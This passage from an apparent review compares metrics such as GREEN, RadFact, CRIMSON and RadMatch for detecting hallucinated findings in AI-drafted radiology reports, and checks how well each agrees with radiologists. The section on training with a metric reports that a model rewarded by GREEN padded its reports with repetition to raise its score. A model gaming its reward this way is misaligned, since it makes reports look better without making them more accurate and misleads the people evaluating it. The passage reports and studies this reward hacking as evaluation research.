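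GREEN also produces explanations that help find repeated hallucinations. For a whole test set, the software groups similar explanations in each category and prints the most typical ones. In a sample summary from Ostmeier and colleagues, the typical invented finding is a small right pleural effusion. A developer could then check whether the model adds that finding to many patients' reports.

Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, reprint the GREEN prompt, which includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." An invented finding appears only in the draft and an omitted one only in the reference, so a judge that followed this instruction literally would skip the first two error categories. Judges do report such errors, so they evidently don't follow it literally, but it may make their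 counts less consistent.

Bologna and colleagues' own metric, VERT, uses this prompt but also asks the judge to give the draft an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1 after listing the errors. No formula connects the score to the errors, so you can't calculate the example's VERT score by hand.

They compared VERT with two more explicit methods. One tells the judge to use a formula with M matched findings, S significant errors and I insignificant errors:

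score = M / (M + 2S + 0.5I)

The example would score 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. The other method is a written scale, on which several significant errors place a draft between 0.25 and 0.49. Bologna and colleagues preferred VERT because, overall, its scores agreed better with radiologists' scores. The disadvantage is that a user who disagrees with a VERT score can read the list of errors but can't tell how much each one contributed to it.

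The judges' counts were also tested on real reports with one to three inserted errors. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. An evaluator who relied on these counts could wrongly conclude that a model invents more findings than it omits.

### Checking each statement: RadFact

Bannur and colleagues developed RadFact to avoid fixed error categories. A language model splits the draft and the reference into phrases with one finding each. It then decides whether the reference entails each draft phrase, meaning that the phrase must be true if the reference is. It also checks whether the draft entails each reference phrase, which shows what the draft left out.

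logical precision = draft phrases that the reference entails / all draft phrases
logical recall = reference phrases that the draft entails / all reference phrases

In the example, the reference entails two of the draft's four phrases (cardiomegaly and no pneumothorax) but not the other two (right effusion and pneumonia), so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. The draft entails two of the reference's three phrases, so recall is 2/3 = 0.67. Putting the effusion on the wrong side lowers both scores, because neither report entails the other's effusion.

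Entailment is stricter than similarity, and it works in one direction at a time. In one example from the RadFact prompt, a reference contains the phrase "persistent consolidation in the left lung base," which entails that there is consolidation at the base of the left lung. The reverse is not true, because a report that only mentions consolidation doesn't establish that it has persisted.

As a result, vague drafts score well on precision, so evaluators need both precision and recall. If the example draft said "pleural effusion" without a side, the reference would entail it and precision would rise to 3/4. Recall would stay at 2/3, because an effusion on an unspecified side doesn't entail a small one on the left.

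A correct phrase can also fail the precision test if the radiologist left that detail out of the reference. For example, if the draft correctly says "no rib fracture" and the reference doesn't mention the ribs, strict entailment counts the phrase as unsupported. Precision therefore measures faithfulness to the reference report, and 1 minus precision is at best a rough upper estimate of the share of phrases that are hallucinations.

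Bannur and colleagues used RadFact and several older metrics to score MAIRA-2's drafts for three collections of chest X-rays. These included PadChest, a Spanish collection, and IU-Xray, which they did not use in training.

| Collection | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 (micro, 14 labels) | RadGraph F1 | RadFact precision | RadFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
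| PadChest | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| IU-Xray | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

MAIRA-2 has its best BLEU and RadGraph scores on MIMIC-CXR, but its lowest RadFact scores. Reporting style probably explains part of this, since a model that has learned one hospital's phrasing will share fewer words with another hospital's reports. The mix of patients also matters, because most IU-Xray studies are normal. RadFact gives credit for each correct normal statement, whereas CheXbert F1 counts only diseases, so the same drafts can score best or worst on IU-Xray depending on the metric.

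RadFact gives every phrase the same weight, so an invented pneumothorax lowers precision as much as invented mild arthritis in the spine. If a draft includes boxes marking where each finding is in the image, RadFact can score those too.

### Weighting findings by importance: CRIMSON

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, give each finding a weight that depends on its consequences for the patient. The judge, GPT-5.2, first extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and assigns the weights:

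| Type of finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Needs action, not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Needs no action | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib) |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

The judge also receives the patient's age and the reason for the exam, if available. Calcium in the aortic wall has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is unusual at that age.

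For findings that are in both reports, the judge looks for errors in eight kinds of detail, including location, severity, measurements and certainty. Each significant error adds a penalty of 0.5. A wrong lung is significant, while calling a small effusion "tiny" is not. If w is a finding's weight and e is its total penalty, then

C = the sum of w × w / (w + e) over the matched findings
E = the sum of the weights of the findings that are only in the draft
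W = the sum of the weights of all findings in the reference

The final score is (C − E) / W if C ≥ E. Otherwise it is −(E − C) / (1 + E − C), which approaches −1 as errors accumulate. An omitted finding lowers the score because it adds to W but not to C. If the reference describes no abnormality that carries weight, a draft scores 1 as long as it does not invent one.

In the example, suppose the judge gives the effusion and the pneumonia a weight of 0.5 each and the mild cardiomegaly 0.25. The effusion is on the wrong side, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. The cardiomegaly contributes its full 0.25. C is then 0.5, E is 0.5 because of the pneumonia, and the score is 0.

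Baharoon and colleagues chose the scale so that a normal template scores 0 when the patient has an abnormality. By this measure, the example draft is no more useful than the image-blind template from the previous section. It would score 0.67 if it left out the pneumonia, and 0.33 if it kept the pneumonia but named the correct side. If the judge classed the pneumonia as urgent, the score would fall to −0.33. The score depends heavily on the weights, which come from a language model's interpretation of the guidelines.

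CRIMSON excludes normal findings from its score because radiologists differ in how many they write down, and including them would reward models for matching a particular style. But this also excludes the normal findings that matter. For the woman whose doctor asked about free air in her abdomen, a draft could omit "no free air" without losing any points.

### RadMatch: a record of every finding

Corbière and colleagues designed RadMatch to keep normal findings, weight them by importance and let users trace each error to a particular pair of statements. It has three stages.

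**Extraction.** A language model reads each report separately and splits it into findings. A finding is the smallest statement that could have a clinical consequence. For each finding, the model records whether it is normal or abnormal, its side, any change since an earlier exam and any measurements. It also assigns the finding one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine.

The tier of a normal finding depends on the clinical question it answers. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical. A normal finding that answers no clinical question is routine.

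To match the two reports, the model groups findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ. A group can contain several findings from one report, so "bilateral effusions" in one report matches separate left and right effusions in the other. Findings can match even if they contradict each other. For example, "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" are paired and count as one error, rather than as an omission plus an invented finding. The same rule applies to findings on opposite sides.

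A program then checks that every finding is in a group or on the list of unmatched findings. If any are missing, the model tries again, up to two more times. This check can detect omitted findings but not incorrect matches.

**Grading.** Fixed rules and the language model compare each matched pair on ten attributes:

| Attribute | What it covers | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Normal or abnormal | Rules |
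| Laterality | Left, right or both | Rules |
| Location | Position within the organ | Model |
| Extent | Number and spread | Model |
| Grade | Severity | Model |
| Appearance | Shape, edges, density | Model |
| Diagnosis | What the abnormality is | Model |
| Certainty | Definite, probable or possible | Model |
| Comparison | Change since an earlier exam | Both |
| Measurement | Sizes, counts, densities | Both |

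A difference between the draft and the reference report is major if it would change the patient's care and minor if the draft is partly right. Writing "left" instead of "right" is major by rule for most abnormal findings but minor when both findings are routine.

For sizes, the rules flag differences of more than 20% and at least 2 mm, and the model then decides how serious they are. Even judges with detailed clinical rules can disagree about the same pair of sentences. If the reference describes a 5 mm lung nodule and the draft calls it 7 mm, RadMatch's instructions make this a major error, because the difference crosses the 6 mm threshold that guidelines use to decide on follow-up. CRIMSON would treat it as negligible, because it only counts differences greater than 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm.

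Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of five verdicts: correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing or unsupported. RadMatch counts the significant errors, which are those in any tier except routine:

significant errors = missed + unsupported

A finding counts as "missed" if the draft omits it or gets it seriously wrong. "Unsupported" findings are mainly abnormal findings that appear only in the draft. When matched findings have different tiers, the error takes the higher one, so replacing an urgent finding with a routine "normal" counts as an urgent error.

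The example produces this record, with tiers based on similar findings in a case that Corbière and colleagues present:

| Reference | Draft | Verdict | Tier | Significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | Small right pleural effusion | Incorrect, wrong side | Notable | Missed |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | Correct | Notable | None |
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Correct | Routine | None |
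| | Right lower lobe pneumonia | Unsupported | Urgent | Unsupported |

The total is two significant errors, one missed and one unsupported.

An example from Corbière and colleagues shows why normal findings matter. The doctor had asked about a pulmonary embolism, but the draft left out the reference's finding of "no pulmonary embolism." The draft also ruled out a pulmonary oedema that the reference described and reported a pneumonia that the reference did not. RadMatch counts three significant errors and rates the missing embolism statement as the most serious.

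The record also lets a radiologist overrule a decision. This helps because RadMatch assumes a finding is absent if the reference doesn't mention it. In one chest CT, RadMatch counted four significant errors in NV-Reason-CT's draft. The draft described a catheter running into the stomach, an enlarged heart and a widened pulmonary artery, none of which the reference mentioned, and it reported no enlarged lymph node, although the reference listed one measuring 13 mm. The patient had a breathing tube, so the catheter may well have been there without the radiologist reporting it. A radiologist who thinks so can remove that error and keep the other three.

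Error counts depend on which language model judges the drafts. On the same 200 chest X-ray drafts, RadMatch found 1.41 errors per report with Claude Opus 5.5, 1.46 with Gemma 4 31B and 1.62 with GPT-4.1. A difference of 0.2 errors per report between two papers could therefore come entirely from the judge.

Repeating the test with the same judge can also change the result. Over four runs with Gemma, RadMatch gave the same count every time for 99.5% of the chest X-ray drafts, but for only 76% of a set of CT drafts. CRIMSON's scores stayed the same over five runs for 62% of the chest X-ray drafts and 19% of the CT drafts. CRIMSON's results repeat less often partly because its score can shift by a few hundredths, while RadMatch gives whole numbers.

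### What each metric detects

The next table lists the kinds of error that change each score. "As wording" means the error changes the score only because some words differ, so a harmless synonym could have the same effect.

| Metric | Score in the example | Invented finding | Omission | Wrong side | Wrong severity | Negation | Clinical importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | No |
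| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | No |
| BERTScore | Needs the model | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | As wording | No |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.80 | 14 labels only | 14 labels only | No | No | 14 labels only | No |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes | As wording | As wording | Yes | No |
| RadCliQ | Needs the model | Partly | Partly | As wording | As wording | Partly | No |
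| GREEN | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two levels |
| VERT | Needs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two levels |
| RadFact | Precision 0.50, recall 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRIMSON | 0 | If abnormal | If abnormal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four weights, patient context |
| RadMatch | 2 errors | If abnormal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four tiers, clinical question |

A "yes" means that the method can register the error, but its score may not respond as a doctor would want. Baharoon and colleagues tested this with RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in ten categories. A metric passes a case if it ranks the drafts in the order that three radiologists agreed on. GREEN and CRIMSON passed all three wrong-location cases, and the other seven metrics, including RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, passed none.

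CRIMSON and RadCliQ passed all three cases that tested invented findings, but GREEN failed all three, even though it has a category for this error. One reason may be that GREEN's formula gives a score of 0 to every draft with no matched findings, regardless of how many findings the draft invents.

CRIMSON passed all 30 RadJudge cases, but its developers built the test and chose categories, such as patient context, that their metric was designed to handle. With three cases per category, RadJudge is better for finding the kinds of cases a metric handles poorly than for ranking metrics.

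The most important property of a hallucination metric is that it reports unsupported findings separately. A draft with two correct findings and two invented ones has a GREEN score of 0.5, and so does a draft with two correct findings and two omissions. If a change to a model raises its average score, an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model now invents fewer findings or omits fewer. BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ have the same problem when papers report only the overall score.

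Six methods give a separate figure for findings in the draft that the reference report doesn't support. CheXbert reports precision, though only for its 14 labels, and RadFact reports logical precision. GREEN and VERT list findings that appear only in the draft, CRIMSON lists false findings, and RadMatch counts unsupported ones.

These figures still differ in what they count. RadFact's precision counts both the pneumonia and the right-sided effusion in the example as unsupported. RadMatch's unsupported count and CRIMSON's list of false findings include only the pneumonia. GREEN would normally classify the effusion as a wrong location. But the patient has no effusion on the right, so that statement is as much a hallucination as the pneumonia. An evaluator using RadMatch can include such errors by adding the findings marked in its stored records as being on the wrong side.

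## How well automatic scores agree with radiologists

Different metrics can give the same candidate report very different scores, so researchers check them against radiologists' judgments. Radiologists compare candidate reports with reference reports and count the errors. The metric scores the same candidates, and a statistic called Kendall's tau measures how closely its ranking matches the radiologists' ranking.

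### Kendall's tau on four reports

In this invented example, a radiologist and two metrics have assessed two drafts for each of two patients. A higher metric score is better.

| Draft | Patient | Radiologist's errors | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Four drafts make six pairs. A metric ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the draft with fewer errors.

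tau = (correct pairs − incorrect pairs) / all pairs

Metric X puts only B and C in the wrong order, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means the metric does no better than chance, and −1 means it reverses the order. If there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 corresponds to 90% of pairs and a tau of 0.4 to 70%.

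Radiologists often count the same number of errors in two reports, so most studies use a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties. If the radiologist had found one error in both B and C, metric X would have five correct pairs and no incorrect ones. Its tau-b would be 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91, because the radiologist's counts rank five pairs and the metric's scores rank all six.

Metric Y scores the worse draft higher for both patients. Its tau is still (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, because it correctly scores both of patient 1's drafts above both of patient 2's. A metric can get a positive tau just by giving lower scores to drafts for patients who are harder to report on. Comparing only drafts for the same patient would give metric Y a tau of −1.

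### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | References | Candidates | Source of the candidates | Radiologists' task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 chest X-ray reports | 200 | Real reports on other patients | Six radiologists count errors |
| RadEval expert set | 208 chest X-ray reports | 624 | Three report generators | Count significant and insignificant errors |
| RadPref | 100 chest X-ray reports | 200 | MedGemma and a GPT model | Three radiologists rate each candidate from 1 to 5 and mark errors |
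| MetricEval-BodyCT | 100 chest and abdominal CT reports | 300 | Reworded references with planted errors | Two radiologists per candidate log every error |

ReXVal is the usual test of whether a metric agrees with radiologists. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) explain in *RadRef* that its candidates are reports on other patients, picked from the same hospital's archive because they scored highly against the reference on one of four older metrics. No report generator wrote them, so agreement on ReXVal gives limited information about how a metric handles a model's mistakes.

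For MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite each reference report three times in the same style and plant up to seven errors in each version. The radiologists, who didn't know which errors the model had planted, logged 1,582 errors over 600 readings, and 57% of these were invented findings. In the 16 versions without planted errors, they logged three errors over 32 readings.

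### Scores on the benchmarks

The next table gives tau-b for total errors on ReXVal and for significant errors on the other benchmarks. Schwartz and colleagues calculated the "same X-ray" column, which compares only candidates with the same reference. The other figures come from Corbière and colleagues, who took some from earlier papers.

| | ReXVal | ReXVal, same X-ray | RadEval expert set | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
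|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | – | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
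| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Number of words | 0.59 | – | 0.24 | – | – |

RadMatch comes close to the radiologists on ReXVal, scoring 0.79 against their 0.81. But almost every metric does well there, including ROUGE-L, which barely changes when a "no" is missing. On the RadEval expert set, where models wrote the candidates, most older metrics fall to about zero. RadCliQ drops from 0.61 to 0.11, partly because its developers had fitted it to the ReXVal error counts. Xu and colleagues, who built the RadEval set, found that candidates with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more significant errors.

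The last row shows that a good tau can be easy to get. Longer reports contain more errors, so ranking candidates from shortest to longest gives a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal. The same ranking gives 0.24 on the RadEval expert set, where only RadMatch scores higher among the metrics in the table.

Comparing only candidates for the same X-ray removes much of this effect. GREEN falls from 0.63 to 0.40, and ROUGE-L falls to zero. The comparison exaggerates the drop for some metrics, because Schwartz and colleagues counted only invented and omitted findings, and because one of the four candidates for each X-ray was chosen for having the highest BLEU score. BLEU therefore ranks that candidate first even if it is poor, and BERTScore does the same with another candidate, chosen for having the highest BERTScore.

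RadMatch's lead also depends partly on pooling. On the RadEval expert set, RadMatch beats CRIMSON by 0.29 when all candidates are pooled, but by only 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compare candidates for the same patient. The second figure is the relevant one for judging which of two models writes better reports for the same patients.

A smaller study, *Automatic Radiology Report Generation* by Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues, found the same weakness in the text metrics. Two radiologists counted the errors in 47 generated reports. Each found no errors in 29 of them, but BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave very different scores to reports with few errors.

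### When radiologists disagree with each other

On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch agrees with the radiologists on significant errors (tau = 0.45) better than they agree with each other (tau = 0.40). This is a low standard, because a tau of 0.40 means that two radiologists put only about 70% of report pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The radiologists mostly disagree about which errors matter. Their agreement on total errors is 0.69, and they rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. *TransXplainRRG*, a paper on a chest X-ray model, reports a similar problem. Two radiologists sorted the same generated reports by risk and chose the same category for 55% of them (*TransXplainRRG*, 2026). Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for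 near misses, was 0.45.

A metric can exceed the agreement between two radiologists and still be far from perfect. Suppose each radiologist's count combines a shared judgment and some personal variation. A metric that captured the shared judgment perfectly would agree with each radiologist better than they agree with each other, because only the radiologist's count would contain personal variation. For ordinary correlations, if two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.40, each would correlate with the perfect metric at √0.40, or about 0.63. This rule doesn't apply exactly to Kendall's tau, but it shows that a tau of 0.45 could leave a lot of room for improvement.

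Total error counts are a harder test because the radiologists agree on them more. RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists on these counts is only 0.53, compared with 0.69 between radiologists.

### Agreement on invented findings

A metric can agree with radiologists overall and still be poor at detecting hallucinations. Xu and colleagues compared nine metrics with radiologists' counts of each type of error, using only candidate reports for the same patient. CheXbert and the related labeller SRR-BERT tracked significant omissions fairly well, with tau values of about 0.5. None of the nine reliably tracked significant invented findings. GREEN had the highest tau for these, at 0.08, not distinguishable from zero.

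Newer metrics do better. On the same benchmark, Corbière and colleagues report 0.41 for RadMatch and 0.36 for CRIMSON. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the figures for invented findings are 0.63 for RadMatch, 0.44 for CRIMSON, 0.22 for RadFact and 0.16 for GREEN, compared with 0.82 between radiologists.

All of these figures compare a metric's overall score with the number of invented findings. Bologna and colleagues instead used the number of errors of each type that LLM judges reported on the RadEval expert set. These counts agreed with the radiologists' counts at 0.52 to 0.59 for both invented and omitted findings. The methods differ, so the comparison with GREEN's 0.08 is only rough, but it supports counting unsupported findings separately when studying hallucination.

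The judges' error counts are better for ranking reports than for measuring how many errors each one contains. Most of the judges overestimated the number of significant errors in reports with fewer than six and underestimated it in reports with more.

### Telling real errors from harmless rewording

A correlation doesn't show why a metric disagrees with radiologists, so some researchers build pairs of reports with a known difference. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), a benchmark developed with clinicians, some differences are clinically significant errors and others are harmless changes, such as a synonym. A good metric gives low scores for the errors, which *ReEvalMed* calls discrimination, and high scores for the harmless changes, which it calls robustness.

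Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, turned this into a yes-or-no test with 200 pairs of each kind from MIMIC-CXR. For metrics that give a number, they chose the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake. They also asked general-purpose language models to list the differences in each pair and rate how significant each one is.

| Metric or judge | Significant errors recognised | Harmless changes accepted |
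|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19% | 19% |
| BERTScore | 24% | 24% |
| CheXbert | 47% | 49% |
| GREEN | 54% | 42% |
| RadFact | 80% | 56% |
| CRIMSON | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 84% |

BLEU scores correctly separate serious errors from harmless paraphrases only 19% of the time, much worse than chance. This is probably because the serious errors changed fewer words than the paraphrases did.

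Most of the language models, by contrast, find nearly every real error but also treat harmless changes as significant. A judge like this would penalise a report-writing model for using a different style from the hospital's radiologists. Lu and colleagues tried having the judge first list the differences and then rate each one. This raised the share of harmless changes that GPT-5.1 accepted from 43% to 70%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's share from 84% to 51%.

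CRIMSON passed all 30 cases in RadJudge, a test from Baharoon and colleagues, while none of the earlier metrics passed more than a third. GREEN passed ten, CheXbert and RadCliQ eight each, and ROUGE-L two. In some cases the right answer is a tie, and a metric passes these only if its scores differ by no more than 0.01.

For chest CT, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTEST-METRIC*, combined three tests of eight metrics:

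- **Rewording.** A language model rephrased drafts from seven report generators. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on the generator, while GREEN was among the most stable.
- **Planted errors.** The same language model added one, two or many errors to reference reports. With many errors, GREEN fell by 0.61 and BERTScore by only 0.02.
- **Expert ratings.** Clinical experts rated 175 drafts on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.70 on Spearman's scale, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau. CRG, a metric based on CT disease labels, had a negative correlation.

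Nobody independently checked that the language model had made the intended edits, and only two experts rated the drafts. The 175 cases are also unusual by design, so the correlations may not hold for ordinary drafts.

GREEN's good result here conflicts with its tau of 0.15 for total errors on the chest CT half of MetricEval-BodyCT. One possible explanation is that the seven generators probably produced drafts of very different quality, whereas the MetricEval-BodyCT candidates are near copies of the reference with a few planted errors. GREEN may separate bad drafts from good ones but fail to rank several good ones.

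### Why studies disagree about GREEN

Baharoon and colleagues rank CRIMSON above GREEN, and Corbière and colleagues rank RadMatch above both. Bologna and colleagues, who developed VERT, conclude that GREEN is the most robust of the existing metrics. They tested the metrics on the findings sections of the RadEval expert set and on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and has an expert rating from 0 to 5 for each report. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the tau values were:

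| | RadEval expert set | RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GREEN score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN error count | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| RadFact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the model used as the judge. Xu and colleagues tested GREEN with a small model trained for the task and got 0.18 on the RadEval set. Bologna and colleagues gave GREEN's prompt to larger general-purpose models and got about 0.3, although they also left out the set's 60 impressions. On RaTE-Eval, the same prompt gave 0.45 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.29 with Qwen3 30B. Letting the judge reason for longer didn't reliably help, and Opus fell to 0.20 at its highest reasoning setting. A judge trained on one dataset can also do poorly on another. Bologna and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 30B on RaTE-Eval, and it reached 0.58 there but only 0.19 on the RadEval set.

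Whether a metric gives an error count or an overall score can matter more than the choice of metric. GREEN's error count has the highest tau in the table on the RadEval set, where the radiologists counted errors, and the lowest on RaTE-Eval, where they gave an overall rating. Baharoon and colleagues' results for ReXVal show the same pattern. They split the candidates into four groups. GREEN's error count agreed with the radiologists better than CRIMSON's overall score in all four, while GREEN's overall score did so in two.

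Agreement also depends on the dataset. CRIMSON uses rules written for chest X-rays, which may explain its low tau on RaTE-Eval. But it also beat GREEN on body CT, by 0.35 to 0.16, so the type of scan can't fully explain the low tau.

It is harder to rule out that the researchers' own interests affected the results. Baharoon, Bologna and Corbière each led a team that introduced a metric and found that its own metric performed best overall. Baharoon's team also built RadJudge and RadPref, and Corbière's built MetricEval-BodyCT. Xu's team, some of whom had helped develop GREEN, found that GREEN did best in their analysis.

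Results from teams that developed neither GREEN nor CRIMSON are therefore more useful for comparing the two. Lu and colleagues found that CRIMSON did much better than GREEN on chest X-rays. Schwartz and colleagues found a smaller lead for CRIMSON, 0.48 to 0.40, and their own metric scored 0.35. The chest X-ray evidence thus leans towards CRIMSON, while the evidence for other scans is mixed.

RadMatch's results look strong, but all of them come from its developers. They ruled out a better judge model as the reason for its lead on ReXVal by testing it with GPT-5.2, the model that CRIMSON uses. RadMatch scored 0.79, compared with CRIMSON's 0.65. On MetricEval-BodyCT, seven of the eight judge models they tried gave agreement between 0.40 and 0.48, while the eighth, a small medical model, gave 0.17.

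### One question or several stages

Corbière and colleagues also tested whether RadMatch's stages are necessary. They gave both reports to the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, and asked only for the number of clinically significant errors.

| Benchmark | RadMatch | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadEval expert set, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| RadPref, total errors | 0.78 | 0.76 |
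| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, total errors | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The single call agrees with radiologists about as well as RadMatch does, and clearly better on total CT errors. Extracting, matching and grading findings separately therefore doesn't improve the ranking.

Corbière and colleagues reply that the stages make it possible to check each error, whereas the single call returns only a number. That number also doesn't measure what the prompt asks for, which is significant errors. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists found 0.77 significant errors per report and 2.64 errors in total. The single call reported 2.40, so it seems to have counted nearly all errors, significant or not. RadMatch reported 1.15 significant errors.

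Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were real errors. They agreed less often with its severity ratings, judging 75 of the 100 errors it had labelled significant to be significant. The radiologists saw each decision before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had assessed the reports independently.

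The single call is cheaper and ranks models about as well, but only RadMatch's record shows how many of the errors are unsupported findings.

### When a model trains on the metric

An automatic score can stop matching radiologists' judgments once developers use it to train a model. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a chest X-ray model write four drafts for each study and used GREEN to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model to write drafts more like the best one. For the model CheXagent, average GREEN scores tended to rise with report length. This pattern did not appear in training with BERTScore. According to Corbière and colleagues, reports grew up to 2.5 times longer with GREEN as the reward, mostly through repetition.

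Repeating correct statements can raise a GREEN score. If the invented draft from the first section repeated its two correct statements and the judge counted them again, its score would rise from 0.5 to 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, although the reader would learn nothing new.

Hein and colleagues proposed a correction for drafts longer than the reference, which divides the GREEN score by the ratio of the draft's length to the reference's. A draft twice as long loses half its score. This removes the reward for padding, but it also penalises a draft that correctly describes something the radiologist left out.

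Corbière and colleagues tested how padding affects scores on ReXVal. Repeating each candidate report in full raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average but barely changed RadMatch's error count, because a repeated finding matches the same finding in the reference. Adding three hedged abnormal findings raised RadMatch's count by 2.3 errors per report, as it should.

These tests used fixed text, but training a model on a metric can expose weaknesses that nobody tested for. RadMatch doesn't penalise extra normal statements, and an image-blind template already beats most CT models on its count. A model trained to minimise that count might learn to report fewer abnormalities. Developers who train on one metric therefore need to evaluate the result with a different metric, and preferably with radiologists too.

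## Measuring errors in retinal reports

Researchers built the metrics in the last two sections for radiology, mostly for chest X-rays. Retinal reports describe different anatomy and lead to different decisions, so they need their own measures of error. In this invented example, an ophthalmologist has written a report on a photograph of the retina of a patient with diabetes:

> Left eye. Moderate diabetic retinopathy with small haemorrhages. Hard exudates near the centre of the macula. Refer to the eye clinic.

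A model drafts this one:

> Left eye. Moderate diabetic retinopathy with small haemorrhages. New blood vessels at the optic disc. Refer to the eye clinic.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Hard exudates are fatty deposits left by leaking vessels, and near the centre of the macula they can mean that swelling threatens the patient's sight. New blood vessels are fragile, bleed easily and belong to the most severe grade of the disease. The draft omits one important finding and reports another that isn't there.

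### What a retinal report has to get right

| Detail | Why an error matters |
|---|---|
| Eye | The two eyes can have different diseases, and a doctor could treat the wrong one |
| Type of lesion | Drusen (deposits under the retina) may only need monitoring, but fluid from new vessels needs prompt treatment |
| Location | Exudates are more dangerous near the centre of the macula |
| Retinal layer | Fluid within the retina and fluid under it can point to different diseases |
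| Thickness | A thin nerve fibre layer is a sign of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, while a thick macula suggests swelling |
| Grade | The severity of the disease affects how soon the patient needs treatment or another exam |
| Referral | A missed urgent referral can cost the patient their sight, and unnecessary ones fill up clinics |

CheXbert's 14 chest X-ray labels include no retinal disease, so CheXbert would extract nothing useful from either example report. Its "oedema" label refers to the lungs, but a mention of macular oedema might trigger it by mistake.

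One solution is to build a new list of labels. *LLM-Bootstrapped Targeted Finding Guidance for Factual MLLM-based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a set of findings for an ophthalmology dataset. An ophthalmologist checked 50 random reports and judged that the labels covered the key clinical information in all of them and that a language model had labeled every report correctly. Even with no failures in 50 reports, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

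Measurements need a different check, because a wrong number is an error even if the rest of the sentence is right. In *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o extract 684 values from 20 reports and scored the values separately from their units and punctuation. *Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) checks whether a generated report includes all six measurements that the model received and correctly describes each as above or below average. This tests the report's faithfulness to the measurements but not their accuracy.

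### Word overlap in very short reports and templates

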